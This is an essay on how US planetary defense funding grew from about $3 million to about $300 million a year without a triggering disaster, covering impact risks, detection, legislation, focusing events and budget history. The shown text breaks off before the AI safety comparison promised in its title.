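# Planetary Defense: How Asteroid Protection Was Funded Without a Disaster, and Whether AI Safety Can Follow

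## Asteroid impacts, the program that watches for them, and the panic-neglect pattern

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's orbit, usually defined as within about 30 million miles. Most NEOs are asteroids, which are made of rock or metal. They range from a few meters to nearly 40 kilometers across, and most pose no risk of hitting Earth. Planetary defense is the work of finding and tracking the ones that could hit, deflecting one if necessary, and preparing for an impact.

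In the United States, NASA is mainly responsible for planetary defense. Its yearly spending on this work rose from roughly $3 million in 2008 to roughly $300 million in 2024, though no asteroid has caused mass death in modern times. Governments more often pay for protection after a catastrophe than before one, so people who want protection against other dangers, including AI, have reason to ask how this funding grew without one.

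### What an impact does

Speed, composition, angle and location all affect the damage, but size is the best single predictor. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný and colleagues, 2024) modeled the whole NEO population from telescope surveys and estimated how often objects above a given size hit Earth. The intervals below for 140 meters and 1 kilometer come from that paper. The last interval comes from *Will an asteroid hit Earth*, a page by The Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration.

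| Diameter | Typical effect | Average interval between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | Explosion in the air, broken windows, injuries | Decades to a few centuries (estimates disagree) |
| 140 m | Devastation of a region | About 20,000 years |
| 1 km | Possible worldwide effects | About 640,000 years |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | About 100 million years |

A 20-meter object rarely reaches the ground in one piece. *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 2025) explains that air presses harder on the front of the object than on the back, flattening it until the pressure exceeds the strength of the rock. The object then disintegrates, and its energy of motion goes into a burst of hot air and a shock wave. This happened over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013. The object was about 18 meters wide and exploded 14.5 miles up with the force of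 30 atomic bombs, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General (2025). The explosion injured more than 1,000 people, so Johnson's rule of thumb that stony objects under 30 meters are unlikely to do any damage on the ground seems to understate the risk. In 1908, a somewhat larger object, perhaps 40 meters across, flattened 2,200 square kilometers of Siberian forest near the Tunguska River.

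The rate of small asteroid impacts is uncertain. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) reports that counts of fireballs in the atmosphere give one impact by a 10-meter object every two or three years, while extrapolations from telescope surveys give one every 20 to 40 years. Nesvorný and colleagues, who estimate about 40 years, call the gap a problem. They suggest that small asteroids may be darker than their model assumes, which would make telescopes miss more of them. Their rates imply a 20-meter impact every few centuries. If the tenfold gap holds at that size too, the fireball counts imply one every few decades.

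For 140-meter objects the estimates agree much better. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated 5 million NEOs for 150 years each, and three hit Earth. That is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. With about 22,800 such objects thought to exist, it implies one impact every 11,000 years. Three hits is a tiny sample, and most recent studies put the interval nearer 25,000 years. Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate works out to about 22,000 years, so six decades of discoveries have barely changed the estimate. Over a 71-year lifetime, the chance of such an impact somewhere on Earth is a fraction of one percent.

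The damage an asteroid does depends heavily on where it falls. A 140-meter object might land in the ocean and kill nobody. One of 180 to 200 meters has a small chance of affecting a million people, if it hits a densely populated area.

The location of an impact matters less when the asteroid is more than about a kilometer across. Dust and soot can dim the sun around the world and cool the surface, debris falling back through the atmosphere can start fires on several continents, and acid rain may follow. In the worst cases, photosynthesis stops. An asteroid about 10 kilometers across most likely killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Nugent and colleagues note that models of these global effects are hard to validate because the evidence comes from stand-ins such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. They also warn against averaging the risk across sizes, because an average hides the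 rare impact that could affect everyone.

### From a moving dot to a deflection

Planetary defense starts with detection. Survey telescopes look for points of light that move against the stars. NASA pays for several of these surveys, including the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. Ground telescopes have trouble seeing dark objects and miss almost everything that approaches from the direction of the Sun. In July 2019 astronomers found an asteroid 60 to 130 meters wide on the day it flew past, well inside the Moon's orbit.

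When astronomers establish that a particular asteroid will miss Earth, the estimated risk of an impact falls, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. The official goals therefore concern survey completeness, the share of the estimated population above a given size that astronomers have found.

Observatories then send their sightings to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which identifies the object and computes a first orbit. The Center for Near Earth Object Studies, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, calculates a more precise orbit and checks it for possible impacts over the next century. Calculating an orbit means finding the ellipse that best fits all the sightings, according to NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch*. A few nights of data leave a wide range of possible paths, which later observations narrow.

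Characterization means learning what the object is like: its size, mass, shape, spin and composition. Even size is difficult, because a telescope measures brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look just like a small bright one. The standard conversion is

D = (1,329 km ÷ √p) × 10^(−H/5)

where D is the diameter, H the brightness on astronomers' scale (higher numbers are fainter) and p the share of sunlight the surface reflects. At H = 22, an asteroid that reflects 14% of the light is about 140 meters wide. One that reflects 5% is nearly 240 meters wide and, at the same density, has almost five times the mass. Infrared telescopes get around much of this, since they pick up the heat an asteroid gives off.

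NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object larger than 10 meters has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It last did so in early 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose calculated chance of impact in 2032 passed 1% in January and fell to almost nothing in February. Astronomers describe the risk to the public using the Torino Scale, which runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (certain collision, global catastrophe). One international group endorsed by the United Nations works on warnings and another on possible space missions, but neither can oblige any country to act.

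The last step is to deflect the asteroid or, if it is small or discovered late, to evacuate the area at risk. A spacecraft can ram the asteroid, pull it slowly off course by gravity, push it with a beam of ions, or set off a nuclear explosion. NASA has tried only ramming. The push can be tiny if it comes early. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimeter per second moves it about 3,200 kilometers over ten years, or half the Earth's radius, and the resulting change in its orbital period usually adds more. With a month's notice, the same push moves it about 26 kilometers.

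### Laws and offices

Scientists began to take the hazard seriously in 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had ended the age of the dinosaurs. In 1989 the asteroid 1989 FC passed close to Earth. A professional society of aerospace engineers took its recommendations to the House science committee, and in September 1990 the House directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. The House described the chance of a large impact as extremely small and preparation for it as "only prudent", in language that NASA reprinted in the first workshop's report.

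That report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992), was the work of a NASA workshop with 24 members from four continents. It proposed a network of ground telescopes to look for objects larger than 1 kilometer. The workshop expected the network to complete a nearly full census in about 25 years, compared with several centuries at the discovery rate of the time.

Congress wanted a faster search for near-Earth objects (NEOs). In a recollection published by SpaceRef, David Morrison dates the ten-year deadline to the week in 1994 when comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. NASA asked a committee how to meet the deadline but, Morrison wrote, effectively rejected its recommendations. NASA did not start a Near-Earth Object Observations Program until 1998, when it also took on the goal of finding 90% of NEOs of 1 kilometer or more within ten years. Accounts differ on whose decision this was. The National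 Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) says NASA adopted a goal that Congress had authorized. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, a 2022 article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, says Congress gave the order.

The second goal was much harder. In 2003 a NASA study team identified 140 meters as the size at which an impact could devastate a region badly enough to disrupt a national economy. Two years later Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects (NEOs) that size or larger by 2020. The Act also made detecting NEOs one of NASA's statutory purposes. There may be 25,000 NEOs of at least 140 meters, according to the National Science and Technology Council, compared with at most 1,000 of a kilometer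 or more. The smaller ones are also far fainter.

For years, NASA's planetary defense work consisted of little more than searching for asteroids. In 2010, the White House science office recommended research on deflection as well. A 2014 audit found a single executive running a loose collection of research projects and recommended a formal program. NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office's first flight project was the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that hit the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 and changed its orbit. The next is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope for finding the objects that the 2005 Act covers. It will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor* page, and the agency has committed to launching it by June 2028. In October 2026, NASA announced that the telescope's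 sunshade was ready, though the telescope was still in development (NASA, 2026).

### How the money reaches the program

Each year the White House sends Congress a budget request, the sum it wants each agency to have in the fiscal year that begins on October 1. Congress doesn't have to follow the request. The House and Senate appropriations committees write their own figures, and the sum that both chambers pass and the president signs is the appropriation. NASA can then commit the money through contracts and grants, and the payments may stretch over several years. Authorization acts, such as the one that set the 2005 survey goal, set aims and permit programs but provide no money. The appropriations committees can also attach instructions. For fiscal 2022, the House committee directed NASA to spend at least $143.3 million on NEO Surveyor, the amount the White House had requested. The spending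 bill became law on March 15, 2022, more than five months into the fiscal year.

Planetary defense is part of NASA's Planetary Science Division, where it competes for funding with missions to Mars and Jupiter's moons. A budget line, which is a separately named entry in NASA's budget, gives an activity some protection from that competition. Planetary defense money pays for a base program of telescopes, orbit calculation and research every year. It also pays for flight projects, each of which builds one spacecraft, costs a great deal during construction, and then ends. Total funding can therefore rise because the base program has grown stronger or only because NASA is building an expensive spacecraft.

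### Panic, neglect and what it would mean to escape them

In a panic-neglect cycle, money and attention increase after a disaster and decline as the memory fades. The phrase "panic and neglect" comes from writing on health security, the protection of populations against epidemics. A working group convened by the World Bank used it in the title of a 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. Two years later, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization set up, criticized the same pattern in *A World at Risk*. After an outbreak, frightened governments release emergency money and promise to be ready next time. When cases fall, they turn to other needs, and the funding ends before anyone has built much that lasts.

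The American economist Anthony Downs had described something similar in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. At first a problem exists, perhaps a severe one, but only experts and interest groups care. Then the public discovers it with alarm, and with great confidence that something can be done. Next people realize what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines. Finally, the problem enters a long period in which it gets only occasional attention.

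Downs wrote about public attention, while the health writers are mostly concerned with budgets. He didn't think it took a disaster to start the cycle, and he thought people lose interest because they get bored or see how much a solution would cost, even if the problem is as bad as ever. He was also more hopeful about what remains, because agencies and programs founded in the enthusiastic stage often survive and keep working after the public has lost interest.

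Asteroids fit Downs's theory rather badly. He expected the full cycle when a problem hurts a minority, stems from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and is dull to watch. Asteroids harm almost no one in a normal year, nobody profits from them, and they are exciting to watch. By his criteria, they should be one of the easier problems to keep in public view.

A program must pass three tests to count as having escaped the panic-neglect cycle. The first is that its growth did not come from a triggering disaster, meaning a harmful event that leads a government to start or sharply increase its spending. A program can still pass if its growth came from a focusing event, which is sudden and striking but may be harmless, like the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 and hurt nobody.

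The second is persistence, which means that funding doesn't collapse when attention falls. This can be tested only in years when little draws attention to asteroids, and the base program is a better test than spacecraft spending, which drops at the end of a project whatever the public thinks.

The third test is adequacy, which means the program must have enough money to meet its stated goal. Without this test, a neglected program could pass the other two because its budget of a few million dollars a year was too small for anyone to bother cutting. Planetary defense is easier to judge on adequacy than most programs because Congress wrote its goal into law, specifying the size of asteroid to look for, the percentage to find and the deadline.

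## What counts as a triggering disaster, and whether there was one

Whether planetary defense grew without a triggering disaster depends on which events count as triggers and whether any of them brought in money. Between 1989 and 2025, one asteroid passed Earth before anyone had seen it, a comet hit Jupiter in view of the world's telescopes, a meteor injured more than a thousand people in Russia, and astronomers several times announced possible impacts that later observations ruled out.

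### Four kinds of event

A disaster kills many people or does so much damage that a national government has to respond. A small harmful event does damage, but the place it hits can cope. In a near miss, nobody gets hurt, but for a while it seems somebody might, either because an object passes close to Earth or because astronomers calculate a noticeable chance of an impact and later withdraw the estimate. A harmless spectacle puts no one in danger and only shows people what an impact looks like.

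Only harmful events can be triggering disasters, but any of the four can be a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces that term to the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*. Kingdon described three streams of activity in government: problems competing for officials' attention, solutions that specialists have put forward, and politics. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians believe the public mood to be. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates can push their proposal through. Statistics about a problem and feedback from existing programs can help open a window, but Kingdon thought these were often too weak alone, and that a problem needed a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

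Statistics are especially weak for asteroids. Melamed (2021), in *The First Line of Defense*, applied Kingdon's scheme to planetary defense and noted that the average yearly damage from a very rare, very destructive hazard is tiny. He suggested instead counting the fireballs that enter the atmosphere each year, which would at least show how often objects hit.

In 1997, Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, made Kingdon's loose idea more precise. He defined a "potential focusing event" as sudden and fairly rare, with policymakers and the public learning of it at almost the same time. The event must also harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal that one could be harmed, so near misses qualify.

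Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will change anything. Most disasters bring more news coverage and speeches, but many lead to nothing more. School shootings, for example, capture the agenda but rarely change policy, according to DeLeo and colleagues. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to come from accumulated experience with a problem rather than from a single event.

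A disaster can put a problem on the political agenda almost by itself, because the victims demand a response. A near miss has no victims and can just as easily reassure people as worry them, so someone has to explain why it is worrying. An impact on another planet needs even more explanation. Near misses and distant impacts should therefore have the most influence when specialists already have a proposal and can present it while officials are paying attention. A small harmful event falls between these and a disaster, and its influence depends heavily on how many people see it.

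### From Asclepius to the asteroid films

The asteroid 1989 FC, later named Asclepius, narrowly missed Earth in March 1989, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. In *Threat Of Asteroid Strike* (1990), AIAA, the aerospace engineers' society that took the matter to Congress, estimated that an object of that size probably passes undetected every two or three years. It also noted that no one had searched systematically for such objects before 1973. Within months the House had told NASA to hold its two workshops.

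Chronologies of planetary defense sometimes credit the discovery of the Chicxulub crater instead. The impact that formed this buried crater in Mexico probably ended the age of the dinosaurs, but finding the crater harmed no one, and in Kingdon's scheme the discovery is closer to a statistic than to a crisis. The dates don't fit well either, because geologists published their identification of the crater in 1991, the year after the House acted.

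Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 is a much stronger candidate. Its discoverers first photographed it in March 1993, in the same week that a House subcommittee held its first hearing on the asteroid threat, and within about two months astronomers expected it to hit Jupiter. In July 1994, 21 pieces up to two kilometers wide struck the planet, leaving clouds of debris thousands of miles across. By Birkland's definition it was an odd focusing event. It wasn't sudden, since astronomers had seen it coming for more than a year, and it threatened no community on Earth. But it showed that large impacts still happen, and officials and the public saw the pictures at the same time.

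The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense*, a policy history published in 2014, treats the comet as the turning point. Before it, only scientists and a few people in NASA and Congress had paid close attention to asteroids. Without it, the policy would probably have advanced "far more slowly, if at all". The case rests on what came next:

- Later in 1994 the House passed a bill telling NASA to catalog within ten years the comets and asteroids larger than 1 kilometer that cross Earth's orbit.
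- The bill never became law, but NASA convened a new working group under Gene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, which reported in 1995.
- In early 1997 Shoemaker asked Congress for more money, and the House backed a faster search.
- NASA's 90% goal and its observations program followed in 1998.

NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast also write in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that the agency set up the program "in the wake of" the collision.

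"If at all" still seems too strong. The first workshop had published its plan for a telescope network in 1992, two years before the impacts. The plan already had a powerful supporter in Representative George Brown, whose committee had asked for the study. According to NASA's notice of his death, he was also behind the committee's challenge to NASA after the comet hit. The comet gave the plan's supporters an argument that anyone could understand. Without it, some kind of survey would probably have started anyway, though perhaps years later.

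The asteroid films of 1998 matter less than their timing suggests. That March, the Minor Planet Center messaged astronomers about asteroid 1997 XF11, hoping for more observations. The news got out, and according to EarthSky, most media outlets mistakenly played up the prospect of an impact. Two scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then analyzed the orbit more thoroughly and found that Earth had never been in danger. *Deep Impact* opened in May and *Armageddon* in July. Between the two releases, on May 21, witnesses discussed the 90% goal at a House subcommittee hearing, listed in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) as "Asteroids: Perils and Opportunities".

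The films and the false alarm at most publicized a decision that was already close. NASA's program began the same year, but the ten-year census had been in a House bill since 1994, and the House had been pressing for a faster search in 1997.

### Apophis: a near miss before a mandate

In December 2004, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth in 2029 at 2.7%. More observations then cut it to zero, according to South Plains Astronomy's *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection* (2021). In 2005, Congress passed the Act that set the 140-meter survey goal.

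The Apophis scare preceded the Act and may have helped it pass, but the 140-meter threshold dates from 2003, before anyone had discovered Apophis. Advocates were already lobbying that year. *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) reminded legislators of what Shoemaker-Levy 9 had done to Jupiter nine years earlier. The letter also shows that advocates can use an event long after it has left the news, which fits the research on accumulated experience better than the idea of a single dramatic window of opportunity.

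### Chelyabinsk: the one event that hurt people

The explosion over Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013 is the only modern event in this history that did serious harm. Winning (2013) reported in *The Moscow Times* that it injured more than 1,500 people, mostly with cuts from broken glass, and caused more than $33 million in damage. That is a small toll for a natural disaster, but the explosion fits Birkland's definition better than any other event in this history because it came without warning, hit one identifiable region, and appeared in hundreds of videos. By coincidence, a small asteroid passed less than 18,000 miles from Earth's surface at almost the same time.

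Congress reacted quickly. The House Science Committee held a hearing on March 19 in response to the two events, according to its senior Democrat (Johnson 2013, *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Eddie Bernice Johnson*). NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, testified that at current budgets the agency would miss its 2020 survey deadline by ten years, according to Physics Today (2013). In October the UN General Assembly authorized the International Asteroid Warning Network, and the network's companion group on space missions met in February 2014. Melamed counts this as one of the field's two clearest policy windows, along with the one in the 1990s.

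It is harder to say how much Chelyabinsk had to do with NASA's later reorganization. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg note in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* that NASA's formal planetary defense role in 2016 followed the explosion and reflected growing concern about impacts. But three years separated the two events, and a 2014 audit had recommended a formal program in the meantime. The meteor may well have made its advice easier to accept.

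### 2024 YR4: attention without an impact

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. Its calculated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1% on January 27, 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance rose to 3.1% by February 18, then fell to practically zero within days.

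When an asteroid is going to miss Earth narrowly, its calculated chance of impact should rise and then collapse. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid could be on the date in question, and Earth covers a small part of that band. As new observations shorten the band, Earth takes up a larger share of it, and the calculated chance goes up. Once the band no longer includes Earth, the chance disappears. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes 2024 YR4 as having briefly been the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years.

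The same observations left a 4.3% chance of an impact on the Moon. The asteroid had become too faint for every telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it twice in February 2026. NASA (2026) used those observations to rule out a lunar impact and calculated that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometers from the Moon's surface. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives 22,900 kilometers, plus or minus 800, which agrees with NASA's figure if measured from the Moon's center. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimated that the asteroid is about 61 meters wide and reported that it can't hit Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

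The scare tested the warning system and drew some support for planetary defense in Washington, but it brought no new money in the spring of 2025. On February 14, near the height of the scare, Jared Isaacman, then in line to run NASA, wrote on social media that planetary defense seemed "disproportionately underfunded". At a House hearing in May, Representative George Whitesides said it was reasonable to ask whether NASA should spend more on it. But The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reports that the White House had just proposed cuts to NASA's science programs, and no one at the hearing knew how these would affect planetary defense. NASA's science chief, Nicky Fox, told the subcommittee that the agency didn't have the money for a new mission to visit Apophis before its harmless flyby in 2029.

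### Did the events bring money?

Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, thinks this is the normal pattern. His 2023 Planetary Society slides, *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, summarize it as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". The internal events are changes in NASA's priorities, especially in its plans to send astronauts to asteroids. The table below follows his pairing of events, policies and budget requests, and adds the kind of event.

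| Year | Event | Kind | Policy listed | Yearly funding request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Asclepius passes Earth | Near miss | None | Not applicable |
| 1990 | Chicxulub crater | Harmless discovery | Congress orders the Spaceguard study | Not applicable |
| 1992 | Comet Swift-Tuttle reappears | Near miss, on early calculations | None | Not applicable |
| 1994 | Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter | Harmless spectacle | House asks for a survey of 1-kilometer objects | Not applicable |
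| 2004 | Apophis | Near miss | 140-meter survey mandate (2005) | About $4 million |
| 2013 | Chelyabinsk | Small harmful event | House repeats the mandate (2014) | $20 million, then $40 million |

The best evidence for Dreier's view is NASA's spending after 2005. Congress had given the agency a far harder search with a legal deadline, but for five years NASA still spent less than $4 million a year on planetary defense (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). If a frightening asteroid and an act of Congress were together enough to raise the budget, it should have risen then.

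The table supports Dreier less well than it seems to. Four of the six events came before NASA had an observations program, so only Apophis and Chelyabinsk could have led to a larger funding request for it. Dreier's growth figures also begin in 2008, so they omit the step in 1998 from no sustained program to one costing about $4 million a year. That was very little money, but it is the increase that Shoemaker-Levy 9 is most likely to have caused, and every later increase went to the program created then.

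Chelyabinsk is the more difficult case because this time the money did go up. The White House asked for $40.5 million for NEO observations in fiscal 2014, almost double the year before. Dreier thinks it unlikely that the explosion was responsible, because the White House had already finalized the request by February 2013. NASA's budget justification linked the extra money to a mission to capture a small asteroid and bring it close to the Moon, for which NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid. A study group at Caltech had proposed the capture in April 2012, before the explosion, and NASA needed a better plan for its astronauts. *The uneasy state of NASA's human space exploration program* (Foust, 2013) describes how the existing goal of visiting a distant asteroid had few supporters even inside the agency.

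Some evidence points the other way. The White House published the request on April 10, about eight weeks after the explosion and two months later than usual. In January, a NASA spokesman was still calling the capture idea one of several options (Malik 2013, *Is NASA Seeking $100 Million for Wild Asteroid Capture Mission?*). Just before the request came out, a senior administration official told NBC News that the plan had been under discussion for months but "coalesced" after the meteor (Boyle 2013). Universe Today's *Official Confirms NASA Plan to Capture an Asteroid* repeated the claim, but it relied on the same anonymous official, so it isn't independent confirmation. Boyle put the request at $78 million for planning the capture mission and $27 million for finding and studying hazardous asteroids.

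An official promoting an expensive asteroid mission in April 2013 had a strong reason to mention Chelyabinsk, which makes the remark less reliable as evidence. But Dreier cites no document showing when the figure became final. Most likely, the increase was being prepared before the explosion, and the explosion made it easier to approve.

Chelyabinsk may have had more effect on the budget a year later. The 2014 history in The Space Review describes the increase as a one-year boost, with spending projected to return to $20.5 million from 2015. Instead, the White House asked for $40 million again in the next request, the first that officials prepared entirely after the explosion. But the asteroid capture mission was also still planned, so the budget figures can't show which of the two kept the money in place.

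### Could events work with a delay?

An event might also raise a budget years later, through the laws and studies it leads to, and a chain of this kind plausibly led to the first big increase. SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter* (2007) records that a House subcommittee examined NASA's plans for meeting the 2005 mandate in November 2007. The spending law for fiscal 2008 then required a study of asteroid surveys and deflection by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. A'Hearn, who chaired the study's panel on deflection, later described that origin to Congress in *Threats from Space* (2013). The Council reported in early 2010 that NASA's funding was far too low for the 2005 goal. That same winter the White House proposed a fivefold increase, and NASA's budget request referred to the report.

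Dreier accepts that the report helped. But its final version came out in January 2010 and the budget request on February 1, so his objection about Chelyabinsk applies even more strongly here, although an interim version, available since August 2009, weakens it. The chain also can't explain why the money came in 2010 and not in 2006. The needs of human spaceflight would explain the timing, because the administration had just decided to send astronauts to an asteroid.

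The mandate does help explain where the money went. NASA could have funded only a short search for places to send astronauts. Instead it funded a standing survey with a goal set in law, and the survey outlasted the plan to capture an asteroid. The 2005 mandate is the main justification for the $1.2 billion NEO Surveyor. If Apophis helped that mandate pass Congress, and Shoemaker-Levy 9 led to the program that received it, both events have influenced spending decades later. Dreier's rule holds over a year or two but is too simple over twenty years.

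Arguments that rely on long delays are risky, though, because something happens with an asteroid every few years, and with a long enough delay any budget increase can be attributed to some earlier event. The argument is convincing only where documents connect the steps. They connect the 2005 Act to the 2010 report and to NEO Surveyor, but the evidence linking Apophis to the Act is mostly that their dates are close.

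Planetary defense therefore did have triggering events. A near miss led Congress to ask for the first studies, and a comet that harmed nobody later did much to start NASA's program. The narrower claim that no disaster triggered the growth is well supported. Chelyabinsk is the only candidate, and even if it caused the entire $20 million increase in fiscal 2014, that would be about 7% of the rise from $3 million to $300 million.

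## How the budget grew and what drove each increase

After NASA's observations program began in 1998, its yearly cost stayed between about $3 million and $5 million for more than a decade. It rose to about $20 million in fiscal 2012, $40 million in 2014, and $76 million by 2018, then doubled to $157 million in 2019. The table's figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Most come from Dreier, who compiled them from budget documents in 2019.

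| Fiscal year | Budget request | Actual | Share of NASA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | – | About 3 to 5 a year | About 0.03% |
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.02% |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.02% |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.03% |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.11% |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 0.12% |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.23% |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | 0.22% |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 0.26% |
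| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 0.31% |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 0.37% |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 0.73% |
| 2020 | 150 | 160 (House proposal) | 0.72% |
| 2021 | 150 (projected in 2019) | – | 0.71% |
| 2022 | 150 (projected in 2019) | – | 0.70% |
| 2023 | 99.5 (projected in 2019) | 137.8 | About 0.5% |

The projections for 2021 to 2023 leave out NEO Surveyor, which NASA had only just decided to pursue. The figures for the late 1990s and early 2000s are vague because NASA managed all its science as a single portfolio then, and its public accounts lost much of their detail, according to The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Exploration Budget Dataset*.

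Between 2008 and 2023 the budget rose from $3.3 million to $137.8 million, an increase of about 4,076%. The often quoted 4,175% is the new budget as a percentage of the old one. Consumer prices rose by about 40% over those years, so the budget grew roughly thirtyfold after inflation. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2008 budget was so small. Measured from 2012, the budget grew less than sevenfold.

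NASA did not anticipate the increases. In February 2011 it expected to spend $20.6 million in 2014 and $21.1 million in 2016, according to *NASA FY2012 Budget and NEO Program* (2011), a post on a planetary defense blog. Two years later, NASA's *FY 2014 President's Budget Request Summary* requested $40.5 million for 2014 but still planned only $20.5 million for 2016. NASA spent $50 million in 2016. The plans were flat, and each time something pushed the budget above them. If officials had gradually come to see asteroids as more important, their plans should have shown rising budgets.

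### An increase that Congress didn't pay for at first

On February 1, 2010, the White House requested the first big increase, to $20.8 million for fiscal 2011. That May, NASA's science chief, Ed Weiler, told a workshop in Texas that the extra money depended on Congress approving the budget (*NASA Presentation on New Space Plans*, 2010). Congress never passed a regular budget for fiscal 2011. It funded the government through continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that hold most programs near their previous level. Asteroid observations got $7.8 million, which was $2 million more than in 2010 rather than the $15 million increase the White House had requested.

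NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) gives about $20 million for 2011, which would put the first jump a year earlier. The lower figure is more likely. The auditors also put total spending since 1998 at about $100 million, and spending from 2002 to 2009 at $4 million a year. Those eight years plus Dreier's figures for 2010 to 2013 come to $86.5 million. That leaves $13.5 million for 1998 to 2001, a plausible $3.4 million a year. With $20 million for 2011, almost nothing would be left for those four years. (If the auditors' total includes 2014, it is too low on either figure.)

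For fiscal 2012 the White House asked again, for $20.4 million, and this time the program got all of it.

### Why the White House asked in 2010

In 2005, people already knew that a large asteroid impact would be terrible, and Congress had written the survey goal into law. Dreier says the argument for the survey was the same in 2010, so it can't explain why the White House suddenly wanted to pay for it. He thinks the reason was a change in NASA's plans for its astronauts. More generally, he thinks planetary defense gains money when a stronger program, laboratory or legislator backs the work because it serves their own needs.

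NASA had spent the previous years on Constellation, a program to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. In 2009 the new administration appointed a committee to review it, chaired by Norman Augustine, a retired aerospace executive. That October the committee reported that human spaceflight was on an unsustainable course. One of its alternatives was a "flexible path", on which astronauts would visit other places before Mars, including a near-Earth asteroid. The fiscal 2011 budget request canceled Constellation and included more money to find asteroids, which NASA described as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". NASA needed to find more of them because few known asteroids came close enough and slowly enough for astronauts to make a round trip.

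However, the White House asked for the telescope money before it had formally committed to the trip. In *NASA's Fiscal Year 2011 Budget Request and Issues* (2010), a briefing for a February 25 hearing, staff of the House Committee on Science and Technology complained that the request contained no concrete plan or mission to send people beyond low Earth orbit. President Obama did not announce the goal of reaching an asteroid by 2025 until April, and NASA then presented it to the Senate as one stop on the way to Mars. At the time of the request, asteroids were a possible destination along with the Moon and Mars, and the request included $125 million for robotic missions to scout such destinations. The asteroid survey fits in well as a cheap part of that scouting, but there was no approved mission that needed it.

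The change of president doesn't explain the timing either. Obama's first NASA budget, for fiscal 2010, kept the Moon goal and requested $3.8 million for asteroid observations. His second dropped the Moon goal and requested more than five times as much for the observations, so the cause of the increase must have arisen between the two budgets.

Unfortunately for anyone trying to identify the cause, two things did. One was the Augustine review. The other was the National Research Council's study of asteroid surveys, whose final version came out ten days before the request, according to National Academies' *Report Examines Options for Detecting and Countering Near-Earth Objects* (2010). That report, National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), set out what the country could buy at three levels of spending:

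- $10 million a year would continue the existing surveys, support radar observations at Arecibo in Puerto Rico and Goldstone in California, and pay for some research. It would never complete the 140-meter survey.
- $50 million a year, for about four years at the full rate, would probably be enough to complete the survey by 2030 with a ground-based telescope.
- $250 million a year, for somewhat less than a decade, would pay for a survey with backup telescopes and a space mission to test deflection.

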